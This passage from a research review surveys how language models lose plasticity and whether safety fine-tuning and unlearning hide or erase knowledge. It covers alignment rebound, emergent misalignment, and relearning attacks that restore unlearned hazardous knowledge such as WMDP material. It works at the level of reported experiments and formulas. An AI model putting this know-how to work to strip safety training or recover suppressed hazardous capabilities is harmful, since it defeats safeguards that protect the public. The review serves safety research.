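Random changes to the weights are a less targeted repair. Shrink and Perturb scales all weights down and adds noise, much like the formula that Lee's group used to destroy leftover knowledge. Dohare and colleagues applied it in tiny amounts at every step and found that too little noise had no effect, while too much made the loss of plasticity much worse. Applying it once, in a large amount, before fine-tuning puts old knowledge at risk. That matters less if the old task is no longer needed, and *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) points out that transferring a network to a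 new task does not require it to remember the old one. Researchers design newer resets, such as the one in *FIRE* (2026), to balance plasticity against keeping old knowledge.

Other remedies prevent the loss, which shows that it is avoidable but not that it is reversible. Prakash and colleagues combined L2 regularisation with a reward for high effective rank, and this preserved plasticity in all four of their tests. In the same tests, L2 regularisation alone failed on Continual ImageNet, and continual backpropagation failed when they added image classes a few at a time. Dohare's group had reported that each method worked on the task where it failed here. These methods' success evidently depends on details such as tuning, so it is risky to infer from one failed remedy that the damage is permanent.

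Weight decay is the best-tested preventive measure for language models. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights using different amounts of decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. More decay than the usual setting of 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning. In a one-billion-weight model with 140 tokens of pretraining per weight, a setting of 0.3 gave a higher pretraining loss than 0.1 but the best average on six sets of reasoning problems. A model with a higher pretraining loss can therefore adapt better. Han and colleagues did not follow each model's ability to learn through a long series of tasks, so their results don't show that decay prevents a decline over time. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the standard 0.1 and suggest more decay as one possible remedy.

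Loss of plasticity is poorly suited to removing a single capability because it slows the learning of new material in general. A developer who induced it to keep a model from relearning virology would also make the model harder to update for legitimate purposes. It also takes a long time to develop. Dohare and colleagues note that it may not occur over a small number of tasks, and safety fine-tuning is usually short compared with pretraining. In the multilingual models, the slowdown after many billions of tokens was so small that a change in the preceding language hid it, so it would hardly delay anyone who wanted to teach the model something new.

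## Whether fine-tuning makes later fine-tuning harder

Loss of plasticity during pretraining takes many billions of tokens to appear. Fine-tuning uses far less text, but it may repeat the same narrow set of examples many times, which could also make a model hard to change. This would slow someone trying to fine-tune the model into giving harmful answers, but it would also slow a developer trying to correct a fault that users found after release. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) note in *An Emergent Mirage* that too much plasticity is also a risk, because it may make alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) unstable.

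Plasticity seems to affect safety training. Han and colleagues found that more weight decay in pretraining makes models easier to fine-tune, and they saw the same benefit on a safety task, one of the 12 tasks they used. A model that learns more readily from safety training may also learn more readily from harmful training, but they did not test this.

### Overtraining before reinforcement learning

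Developers often fine-tune a model on written solutions first (supervised fine-tuning) and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether too much supervised fine-tuning makes reinforcement learning less effective. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on mathematics problems. They kept one copy after 2 passes through the data and another after 32, then gave both the same reinforcement learning.

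Before reinforcement learning, the 32-pass model scored slightly higher than the 2-pass model, but its token predictions were far more concentrated, with an average entropy of 0.024 compared with 0.184. For a choice between two tokens, an entropy of 0.184 means probabilities of about 95.5% and 4.5%, and 0.024 means about 99.6% and 0.4%.

Reinforcement learning gets little signal from a model this certain of its answers. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues used samples eight answers to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, they score the same and the algorithm favours none of them. This happens in less than 1% of groups for a problem that the model solves half the time, but in about 66% for one that it solves 95% of the time.

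The 32-pass model had much larger gradients during reinforcement learning, yet its weights moved less and its scores improved less. Liu and colleagues link this to its overconfidence and to a loss that curves more sharply around the overtrained weights. The optimiser may also help explain the small weight changes. Adam and its variants divide each gradient by its recent typical size, so a weight moves far only if its successive gradients mostly have the same sign. A weight whose gradient alternates between +10 and −10 barely moves, while one with a steady gradient of 0.1 moves by about the learning rate at every step.

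Overconfidence is less of an obstacle when someone else supplies the answers. Ren and colleagues measure the learning signal from one token as the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the target:

E = Σᵢ (targetᵢ − probabilityᵢ)²

The maximum value of E is 2. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer, and the training example contains the harmful answer. If the model gives each token 50%, E is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If it gives the refusal token 99.6%, E is 0.996² + 0.996² = 1.98. Ren and colleagues associate signals this strong with abrupt forgetting of existing behaviour. Heavy safety fine-tuning could therefore make a model hard to change by reinforcement learning but still leave it vulnerable to supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers.

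### Undoing the overtraining

Liu and colleagues repair the overtrained model before reinforcement learning starts. They first average it with the base model, the version from before supervised fine-tuning:

θ(new) = α · θ(overtrained) + (1 − α) · θ(base)

The default setting, α = 0.5, halves every change that fine-tuning made. The method then finds the tokens where overtraining changed the model's entropy most. For each of these tokens, it returns the 1% of units that contribute most to the model's choice of that token to their base values.

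| EvoLM-4B | Average score before reinforcement learning | Average score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The repair at first cut the model's score by almost half, but reinforcement learning more than recovered the loss. Averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0, so the targeted resets added only half a point. In a second experiment, on tool use with the larger Qwen3-8B, overtraining did less harm. The moderately trained, overtrained and repaired models all finished within 1.4 points of one another.

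This loss of plasticity is therefore not permanent for anyone who has the base model. The experiment is less informative about someone who has only the overtrained weights, because both steps of the repair copy values from an earlier checkpoint. Liu and colleagues leave repair without the base model to future work. On a safety-tuned model, the averaging would also halve the changes from safety training, and an attacker who has the base model might fine-tune it instead. Even without repair, reinforcement learning raised the overtrained model's score by about half, so 32 passes had slowed its improvement without stopping it.

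### Alternating aligned and misaligned training

If fine-tuning made a model permanently harder to change, a model trained on harmful data and then corrected might resist a second round of harmful training. Rao and colleagues tested this with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also tried the opposite order. The data contained 6,000 questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. They tracked misalignment by asking the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and having another language model judge the replies.

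Misaligned replies rose sharply during the first phase of training on risky advice. About 40 safe examples were enough to bring them back down. They stayed low when training on risky advice resumed, so the model seemed to have become resistant to it.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, a second round of training on risky advice misaligned the model again. The pattern was similar for medical advice. They did not establish how length produced the apparent immunity. They also trained only small add-on matrices and left the original weights fixed, so retraining all the weights might still leave some resistance.

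Format can mislead in the same way. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 50,000 mathematics solutions, then asked it to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The share of replies that ignored this instruction rose from 11.4% to 63.7%, although accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.1%. When they changed the labels in the mathematics data from "Question" and "Answer" to "Problem" and "Result", the model learned the mathematics just as well but the share rose only to 31.5%, so much of the damage depended on the labels.

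To show that training has permanently changed a model, researchers should therefore try to reverse the change with several datasets and match the length and format of the answers across phases. Otherwise, the model may appear to resist retraining because of superficial features of the data. As when measuring how much training a model needs to relearn a capability, the test also needs a comparison model, in this case one that skipped the earlier phases.

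### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that alignment is easier to undo than to create, because models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to revert faster the further alignment has moved it from that behaviour.

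Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses data, since predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. The model fits three datasets at once: the pretraining data, the alignment data and a small new set. As the new set grows, the fit to both older sets gets worse, and up to a constant factor

speed of loss on alignment data ≈ k · speed of loss on pretraining data

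where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. With 1 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 million tokens of alignment, k is 10,000. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the soft spring (alignment) much further than the stiff one (pretraining).

Ji and colleagues say the theorem's main limitation is that it assumes how the data are distributed. It also assumes that the model fits all three datasets together, whereas real training uses them in order and the latest data usually have the most influence. The theorem therefore can't predict how many training steps a reversal takes.

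To test whether models resist fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones, and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones. Training loss was lower for later checkpoints trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, although in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). This is weak evidence that models tend to return to their earlier behavior, because answers from earlier checkpoints may be easier to predict.

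The rebound experiments come closer to a real attack. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but ended up less safe after the unsafe examples. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. However, larger models learn many things from fewer examples, so their steeper drop may not come from a pull towards pretraining.

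*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the elasticity account from whole datasets to single training examples.

### A rebound force and a driving force

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) explain the reversal without relying on the size of the pretraining data. Each step of supervised fine-tuning raises the score of the token in the training example and lowers the scores of other tokens in proportion to the probability the model gave them. Training on almost any data therefore weakens the model's most confident predictions.

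Let a be the probability that the model gives an aligned reply. In the simplest version, where a reply is one token and tokens don't influence one another, the change in a at each step is proportional to

a(1 − a) · (R + D), where R = (1 − a) · N₋ − a · N₊

R is the rebound force. N₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the tokens the model uses when its reply is aligned, and it measures how narrow the aligned replies are. N₋ is the same sum for the other replies. D is the driving force, which is positive if the training data resemble the aligned replies more than the others.

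Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, always with the same token, so N₊ = 1. Its harmful replies are spread evenly over ten tokens, so N₋ = 10 · 0.1² = 0.1. Then R = 0.1 · 0.1 − 0.9 · 1 = −0.89. If the refusals are also spread evenly over ten tokens, N₊ is 0.1 and R is only −0.08. On data unrelated to safety, where D is near zero, the first model loses its safety about eleven times as fast as the second. But if both kinds of reply are spread over ten tokens and the model refuses only 10% of the time, R is +0.08, which pushes the model towards refusal.

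Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about narrowness on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained copies to refuse harmful requests with one fixed sentence, ten fixed sentences, ordinary varied answers, or answers in ten different styles. They then fine-tuned the copies on harmful answers or on ordinary instructions. The copies started out equally safe, but those with narrower training lost their safety faster in both cases. Developers may therefore get more durable refusals from varied examples than from repeating the same ones.

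They also found that safety-trained models quickly rebounded to their baseline when trained on unsafe answers, as did misaligned models when trained on harmless ones. The length of the first training phase made little difference to this rebound. For safety training, this is consistent with the conclusion of Ji's group that longer training of the same kind doesn't make the effect more durable.

The reversal didn't remove every effect of the safety training. Huang and colleagues took models whose safety rate had returned to within half a percentage point of the baseline and trained them on safe answers again. The longer the original safety training had lasted, the faster the models relearned. The reversed models also still assigned the original safe answers a higher probability than the base model did. The geometric mean probability per token was about 25% in the base model and 35% in models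 that had received 1,024 steps of safety training before the reversal. A pull towards pretraining alone can't explain why this difference grows with the length of the earlier safety training.

Some of that difference may come from familiarity with the material, because the reversal used answers to the same kind of prompt. With film reviews, about 85% of the increase was present after 128 steps of the first phase. The faster relearning is harder to explain this way, and it also occurred with misalignment. A model that gave harmful advice and was then corrected can look normal but still return to its old behaviour within a few steps of harmful training.

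The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on small amounts of data, and it assumes that the way one example's update affects another stays roughly stable. Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so they tested only the direction of the predicted effects, not their strength.

### Direct tests of safety training

In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether safety training slows the learning of new material. This differs from rebound, which concerns how easily a model returns to something it has already learned. The researchers fine-tuned a model in four stages, the last of which was safety training. After each stage, they gave a copy a small, fixed amount of training on an unfamiliar task and recorded its score. They also measured effective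 rank as a fraction of its maximum.

| Last stage completed | Effective rank | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| Programming | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 0.58 | 60.7 |

The largest single drop, 4.2 points, came at the safety stage. In a separate comparison of four models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights, scores on new tasks were also lower with safety data than with mathematics, programming or long written reasoning. The largest model scored 67.0 with safety data and 72.4 with programming data.

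These results suggest but don't establish that safety training can reduce plasticity. Safety training was the last of four stages, so the drop after it may partly reflect the earlier three, and the scores have no error bars. A score after a fixed amount of further training also depends on both how well the model starts and how fast it learns. If safety training made the model refuse or hedge on ordinary questions, the model could start and finish with lower scores while learning at the same speed.

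The loss of plasticity that Ren's group linked to the readout depended on what the model was learning next. After training on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text from PubMed, the model learned mathematics, programming and general question answering more slowly, but its learning of more biomedical text did not slow comparably. If safety training on biology had the same effect, it would make other subjects slower to learn and leave biology easy to learn, which is the opposite of what a developer would want.

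*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), a paper on preference training, reports that models trained under strong alignment pressure lost capabilities and did not regain them when the pressure was reduced. Weaker alignment training does not aim to reteach the lost capabilities, so the result doesn't show how much training would restore them.

None of these studies put copies of one model through increasing numbers of rounds of safety training and then measured how many tokens each copy needed both to learn a harmless new subject and to recover the suppressed behaviour. Huang's experiments partly address recovery. They varied the length of a single round, and longer safety training did not noticeably delay the return of unsafe answers.

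## Whether safety fine-tuning and unlearning hide knowledge or erase it

Refusal training isn't designed to remove knowledge, so it is unsurprising that harmful answers return after a little more fine-tuning. Unlearning is designed to remove knowledge, but whether it succeeds depends partly on each method's training objective.

### What each method changes

Refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals and makes the refusals more likely. If π(y | q) is the probability that the model gives reply y to request q, training minimises

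L = −E log π(refusal | q)

where E is the average over the training examples. The harmful answer doesn't appear in this formula. It becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all replies must add up to 1.

Gradient ascent works directly on the material to forget. For passages x from the forget set, it minimises

L = E log π(x)

This objective has no lower bound, because log π(x) falls without limit as π(x) approaches zero. Gradient ascent also pushes hardest on tokens that the model already almost never produces. For a single token with probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to the token's score is 1 − p, which is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 0.999 at p = 0.001.

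*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) scores three replies to a question about an invented author by their log likelihood under the original model. The correct answer scored −0.007, a plausible but wrong answer from a model retrained without that author scored −1.0, and a reply that just repeated the word "keen" scored −1.5. Gradient ascent favours the lowest score, so it pushes the model towards gibberish rather than the answer that a properly unlearned model would give.

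Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. It compares the model with π_ref, a frozen copy from before unlearning, and minimises

L = −(2/β) · E log σ(−β · log(π(x) / π_ref(x)))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and β is a positive constant. If r is the ratio π(x)/π_ref(x), the gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, this multiplier starts at 1, falls to 0.18 when the passage is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. As Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) point out in *BLADE*, it never reaches zero. They propose a loss that gives a token no gradient once the model's prediction there is uncertain enough.

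Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activations instead of lowering the probability of particular text. It minimises

L = E Σₜ ‖h(t) − c · u‖²

where h(t) is the activation of a chosen layer at token t, u is a random vector that stays fixed during training, and c sets its scale. The later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the hazardous text was about.

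Developers usually add a second term to an unlearning objective to preserve the model's performance on other text, called the retain set. None of these objectives measures how much information about the forgotten material remains in the weights. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes this gap precise by giving separate bounds for the information about a sensitive fact in a model's output and in its hidden representations. The model's backbone produces the hidden representations, and its decoder produces the output. Making the decoder insensitive to the fact can make the information in the output tiny. But the information in the hidden representations has a lower bound above zero that depends only on the backbone, so changing the decoder cannot eliminate it.

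### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

An early set of experiments suggested that fine-tuning mostly leaves existing capabilities in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count how often certain letters occur in a string, then fine-tuned them to count the letter b, using strings that often contained exactly one more b than a. If pretraining had rarely involved counting b, the models learned the shortcut of counting the a's and adding one. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. The old capability f still runs, and a simple function g changes its result to g(f(x)).

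Two tests supported this explanation. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 units restored much of the ability to count a's. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could still recover the number of a's. In some cases, higher learning rates changed the old computation more.

Jain's group then trained the models to count a's again. The models needed between 100 and 3,000 steps, depending on the pretraining data. A model that had previously learned only to count b's needed 4,500 steps, and learned to count a's only at the higher of two learning rates.

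They repeated the test with models that write short children's stories. Some models learned to include plot twists and then went through fine-tuning meant to remove them. A control model never saw a twist in pretraining. The table shows how many stories contained a twist as the models were then trained on twists. For the fine-tuned models, it shows results for the removal method that suppressed twists most.

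| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never taught twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models showed equally little knowledge at the start, but the two treated models relearned faster. The percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very small samples of stories.

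### Separating recovery from fresh teaching

Researchers can tell whether relearning recovered old knowledge or taught it again by comparing the model with one that never learned the forgotten facts, but building a second large language model for this comparison is expensive.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the problem by testing the model on facts that the retraining doesn't contain. Under their strict definition, unlearning has removed a fact only if the resulting weights have zero mutual information with it. For example, if a model learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 and unlearning removed this fact, the weights should be the same, apart from random variation, as if the true answer were 1949.

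To test for this, they collect facts that can't be guessed from one another and split them at random into two sets, T and V. They unlearn both sets, retrain the model on T alone, and test it on V. Retraining on T cannot teach the model the facts in V, so any improvement on V must come from information still in the weights. The test works because unlearning suppressed both sets in the same way, so undoing the suppression of T tends to undo it for V too.

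Most of their tests used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The facts included the dates of 20th-century events, general-knowledge questions and a version of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, from which they had removed overlapping questions. They compared gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers, and counted only runs that cost at most 5% of the accuracy on other material. Their main measure was

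recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% with every method. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, retraining on T still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

Deeb and Roger also checked the method with invented birthdays. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In a harder test, they taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the knowledge was certain to remain. Accuracy dropped to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining on part of the unlearned set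 quickly raised accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

Facts taught by fine-tuning were harder to recover after some unlearning methods. The recovery rate for birthdays was below 35% after unlearning with gradient ascent or wrong answers, but it stayed high after RMU. Many unlearning benchmarks use facts taught this way, so they may overstate how durably unlearning removes pretrained knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) likewise found that models that handle both images and text forget pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. A model can forget fine-tuned facts without harming its other knowledge by returning to its weights from before the fine-tuning. The paper proves, under some assumptions, that forgetting pretrained knowledge always harms the model's other knowledge.

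The test can show that information remains, but not that it has been erased, because retraining on T might not uncover V if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill teaches the rest.

### When forgetting became irreversible

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu and colleagues looked for the point at which relearning stops working. They classified forgetting by whether brief relearning reverses it and by whether it is catastrophic, meaning that performance collapses on the retain set as well as the forget set.

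| | Retained knowledge survives | Retained knowledge collapses |
|---|---|---|
| **Relearning works** | Reversible, non-catastrophic: typical of a single unlearning request | Reversible, catastrophic: many requests at a low learning rate |
| **Relearning fails** | Irreversible, non-catastrophic: the goal of unlearning | Irreversible, catastrophic: many requests at a high learning rate |

In their main experiments, they tried to make Yi-6B forget scientific abstracts and computer code, and Qwen2.5-7B forget mathematics problems. They compared six methods based on gradient ascent, NPO or random labels, and later added four others, including RMU. Each model received between one and 100 unlearning requests in a row. In the main tests, the relearning data was the forget set itself.

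A single request had shallow effects. Gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate, and other methods lowered it less. Relearning generally brought it back to about 77%. After 100 requests with gradient ascent, the outcome depended heavily on the learning rate:

| Learning rate (relative to the lowest) | Forget set: unlearned | Forget set: relearned | Retain set: unlearned | Retain set: relearned |
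|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | – | 65.5% | – |
| 1 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 1.7 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

At the highest learning rate, the model lost its other abilities too. Even after relearning, it solved none of the problems on a school mathematics test, down from 39.6% originally. On a five-option test of common sense, its score fell from 73.1% to 19.7%, about what guessing would give. The same happened to Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B at a high learning rate. These losses were irreversible within the relearning budget, but they left the models useless.

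Even when the model did not collapse completely, the damage was not well targeted. After six unlearning requests at the highest rate, relearning restored Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set to 70.5%, about nine tenths of its original level. Accuracy on school mathematics, which was not an unlearning target, recovered to only 18.4%, less than half of its original level.

The threshold also varied with the model and the material. With 100 requests at the middle learning rate, Yi-6B recovered its knowledge of abstracts and code. But Qwen2.5-7B, which had been unlearning mathematics, still scored zero on school mathematics after relearning, down from 80.1%.

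Accuracy after unlearning was a poor predictor of which models would recover, since 9.1% and 0.0% both look like complete forgetting. So Xu and colleagues measured how far each layer's average activation had moved along the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most, and averaged the distances across layers. Before relearning, this distance was about 133 at the highest learning rate and about 10 at the two lower ones. After relearning, it was 105 at the highest rate and only 1 to 2 at the others. They argue that small changes, especially near the output, can ruin accuracy while leaving the earlier layers' representations intact. Large changes in many layers, they argue, compound and can't be undone by brief training.

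At the highest learning rate, the four additional methods caused a more selective loss than gradient ascent did. After RMU and relearning, Yi-6B scored 45.5% on the forget set, a loss of 33 points, and 56.8% on the retain set, a loss of 9. However, its retain-set score had dropped to 5.1% before relearning, and the model might have recovered further with more training.

### How strong the "seemingly irreversible" case is

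Xu and colleagues report one case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting that left most other knowledge intact. The unlearning method combined gradient ascent, a retain term and WAGLE, which changes only the weights with the most influence on the forgotten material. After 50 unlearning requests, Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set was 37.8%, and relearning raised it only to 46.9%. In a second run with a higher learning rate, relearning raised accuracy from 27.8% to 31.5%.

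Neither run tried relearning on the forget set itself. The first used retain-set text, half as much as the amount unlearned, and the second used unrelated text. Results from another of their experiments show how much this matters. Using gradient ascent alone, they reduced Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set to zero, then tried different kinds and amounts of relearning data:

| Relearning data, as a share of the forget set's size | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
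|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Ten times the smallest amount of retain-set text brought back nearly all of the knowledge, although testing only the smallest amount would have made the loss look permanent. The first WAGLE run used 50%, and at that amount even this fully reversible loss would still have looked severe. The second run is stronger evidence because it used as much unrelated text as restored 65.7% here, but the two experiments differ in method and number of requests.

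Accuracy also fell on the retain set, which covers material the model was meant to keep. It dropped by 9.6 points in the first run and 14.1 in the second, and relearning restored only about 2 points of each. Repeating the experiment on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B gave similar results, but relearning was again tested only with unrelated text. The results show that WAGLE can resist relearning from unrelated text, but leave open whether it can resist retraining on the forgotten material.

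Failed attempts to recover knowledge with prompts are even weaker evidence that it is permanently gone. Five worked examples, rephrased questions, a standard jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards) and compressing the weights to lower precision all left the gradient-ascent model at 0.03% or less, but relearning returned it to 78.2%.

Long fine-tuning may eventually erase a capability, at least in small networks. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar with rules at several levels, then were fine-tuned on text that left out half of the rules. The networks soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but their internal representations changed much more slowly. If retraining began before the representations had finished changing, the networks relearned most of the deleted rules much faster than an untrained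 network could learn them. After that, the advantage was gone. The lowest-level rules were an exception because an untrained network learned them in very few steps and was always faster.

### Revival by harmless fine-tuning

Relearning can also happen by accident. Developers routinely fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, and this can bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which a model unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters.

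Further training can revive an unlearned skill even when the same training does not teach it to models that never had it. Marosi and Antal used gradient ascent to make chess models forget how to respond to check, then resumed training with no examples of replies to check. Within 12 steps, the models' score for keeping the king safe rose to between 0.81 and 0.91. The same training changed the scores of models that had never learned the skill by less than 0.03.

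The gap between unlearned and never-taught models isn't always so wide. Marosi and Antal tried to remove subject-verb agreement from models trained on web text. Never-taught models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens to learn it as the treated models did, compared with 4 to 11 times for writing chemical formulas. However, the treated models were still better at agreement than the never-taught models before relearning began.

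Shared subject matter, the usual explanation for accidental revival, may matter less than an earlier benchmark suggested. The benchmark found that text closer in topic to the forgotten material revived more of it. Yoon and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair, because the datasets differed in size and larger ones gave the models more training steps. When they gave each dataset the same number of steps and recorded its best result, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, meaningless Latin filler text revived about as much as text about the books.

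They suggest that shared sentence structure matters more. To measure it, they count the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, divide by the length of the longer sentence, and subtract the result from 1. For "cat" and "cart", this gives 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

The main test used a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of those authors. The target questions asked for the ten authors' full names. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second set asked for different authors' full names, in nearly the same words as the target questions. Average similarity to the target questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the first set restored nothing, while fine-tuning on the second restored forgotten names within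 a few updates.

Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and a keyword, the name. Unlearning increased the loss on the template more than on the name, because every answer repeated the template. Training on other authors' names then restored the template, and the forgotten names came back with it. The format of the answers also mattered more than their content in the apparent immunity in Rao's experiments.

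The proposed remedy is to paraphrase the questions in many ways before unlearning, which forces training to act on the names. After 50 steps of unlearning with paraphrases, none of the names returned. Average performance on the retain set also rose from 0.16 to 0.31, although both scores are low. The main experiment used facts taught by fine-tuning, so the remedy may be less effective on pretrained knowledge. Refusal-style safety training was far more vulnerable to fine-tuning on similarly worded questions than unlearning was.

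*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined how the weights move when fine-tuning on unrelated concepts accidentally revives an erased one, in a network small enough to interpret directly. It measured how much of the movement ran parallel to the path of the erasure. The fraction was consistently close to 1, so the fine-tuning was mostly reversing the changes that had erased the concept, rather than disturbing the weights at random until the concept reappeared.

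Huang and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on their driving force. Unlearning can make replies that contain the knowledge rare without changing which of those replies are more likely than others. Training on harmless text that shares more with these replies than with the model's other replies then makes all of them more likely. Their theory covers only knowledge learned in fine-tuning, and they haven't tested it on unlearning.

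Harmless fine-tuning doesn't always revive forgotten knowledge. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that a method called JensUn++ kept such knowledge from returning when three models with 3 to 9 billion weights were trained on retained material. This result doesn't show whether the method would withstand a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge.

### Dominant and minor components

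The location of a change within a model's representations also affects how easily later training reverses it. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, which are independent directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mainly changed the few dominant components that accounted for most of the variation. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but a much smaller share of the changes to minor components.

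Their theory relates both results to σₖ², the variance along component k. The squared change from unlearning is roughly proportional to σₖ², and after T steps of relearning, the share reversed is about

1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

where c is a positive constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 3% in the second. According to this formula, 100 times as many steps would reverse 95% of the second change too. Xiao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't happen reliably in practice, because gradients along minor components tend to cancel out across examples.

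The theory uses a linear approximation, which suits small changes. Large changes in dominant directions can also survive relearning, as in Xu's collapsed models, but the model loses all its other knowledge.

Xiao and colleagues used the finding to build an unlearning method that removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the loss. They tested it on the cybersecurity part of WMDP with Deeb and Roger's procedure, which retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on others. They also combined their method with CIR, an existing technique that removes dominant components from the gradients, and with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of feed-forward layers as different from the originals as possible.

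| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU with CIR, minor components | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

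Targeting minor components made little difference to RMU on its own, but it helped considerably in combination with CIR. With the best combination, the model scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing and lost almost no general knowledge. This result is the clearest sign so far that unlearning can be both targeted and hard to reverse. But the retraining data never included the facts in the final test, so the result doesn't show how quickly the model would relearn them from text that does.

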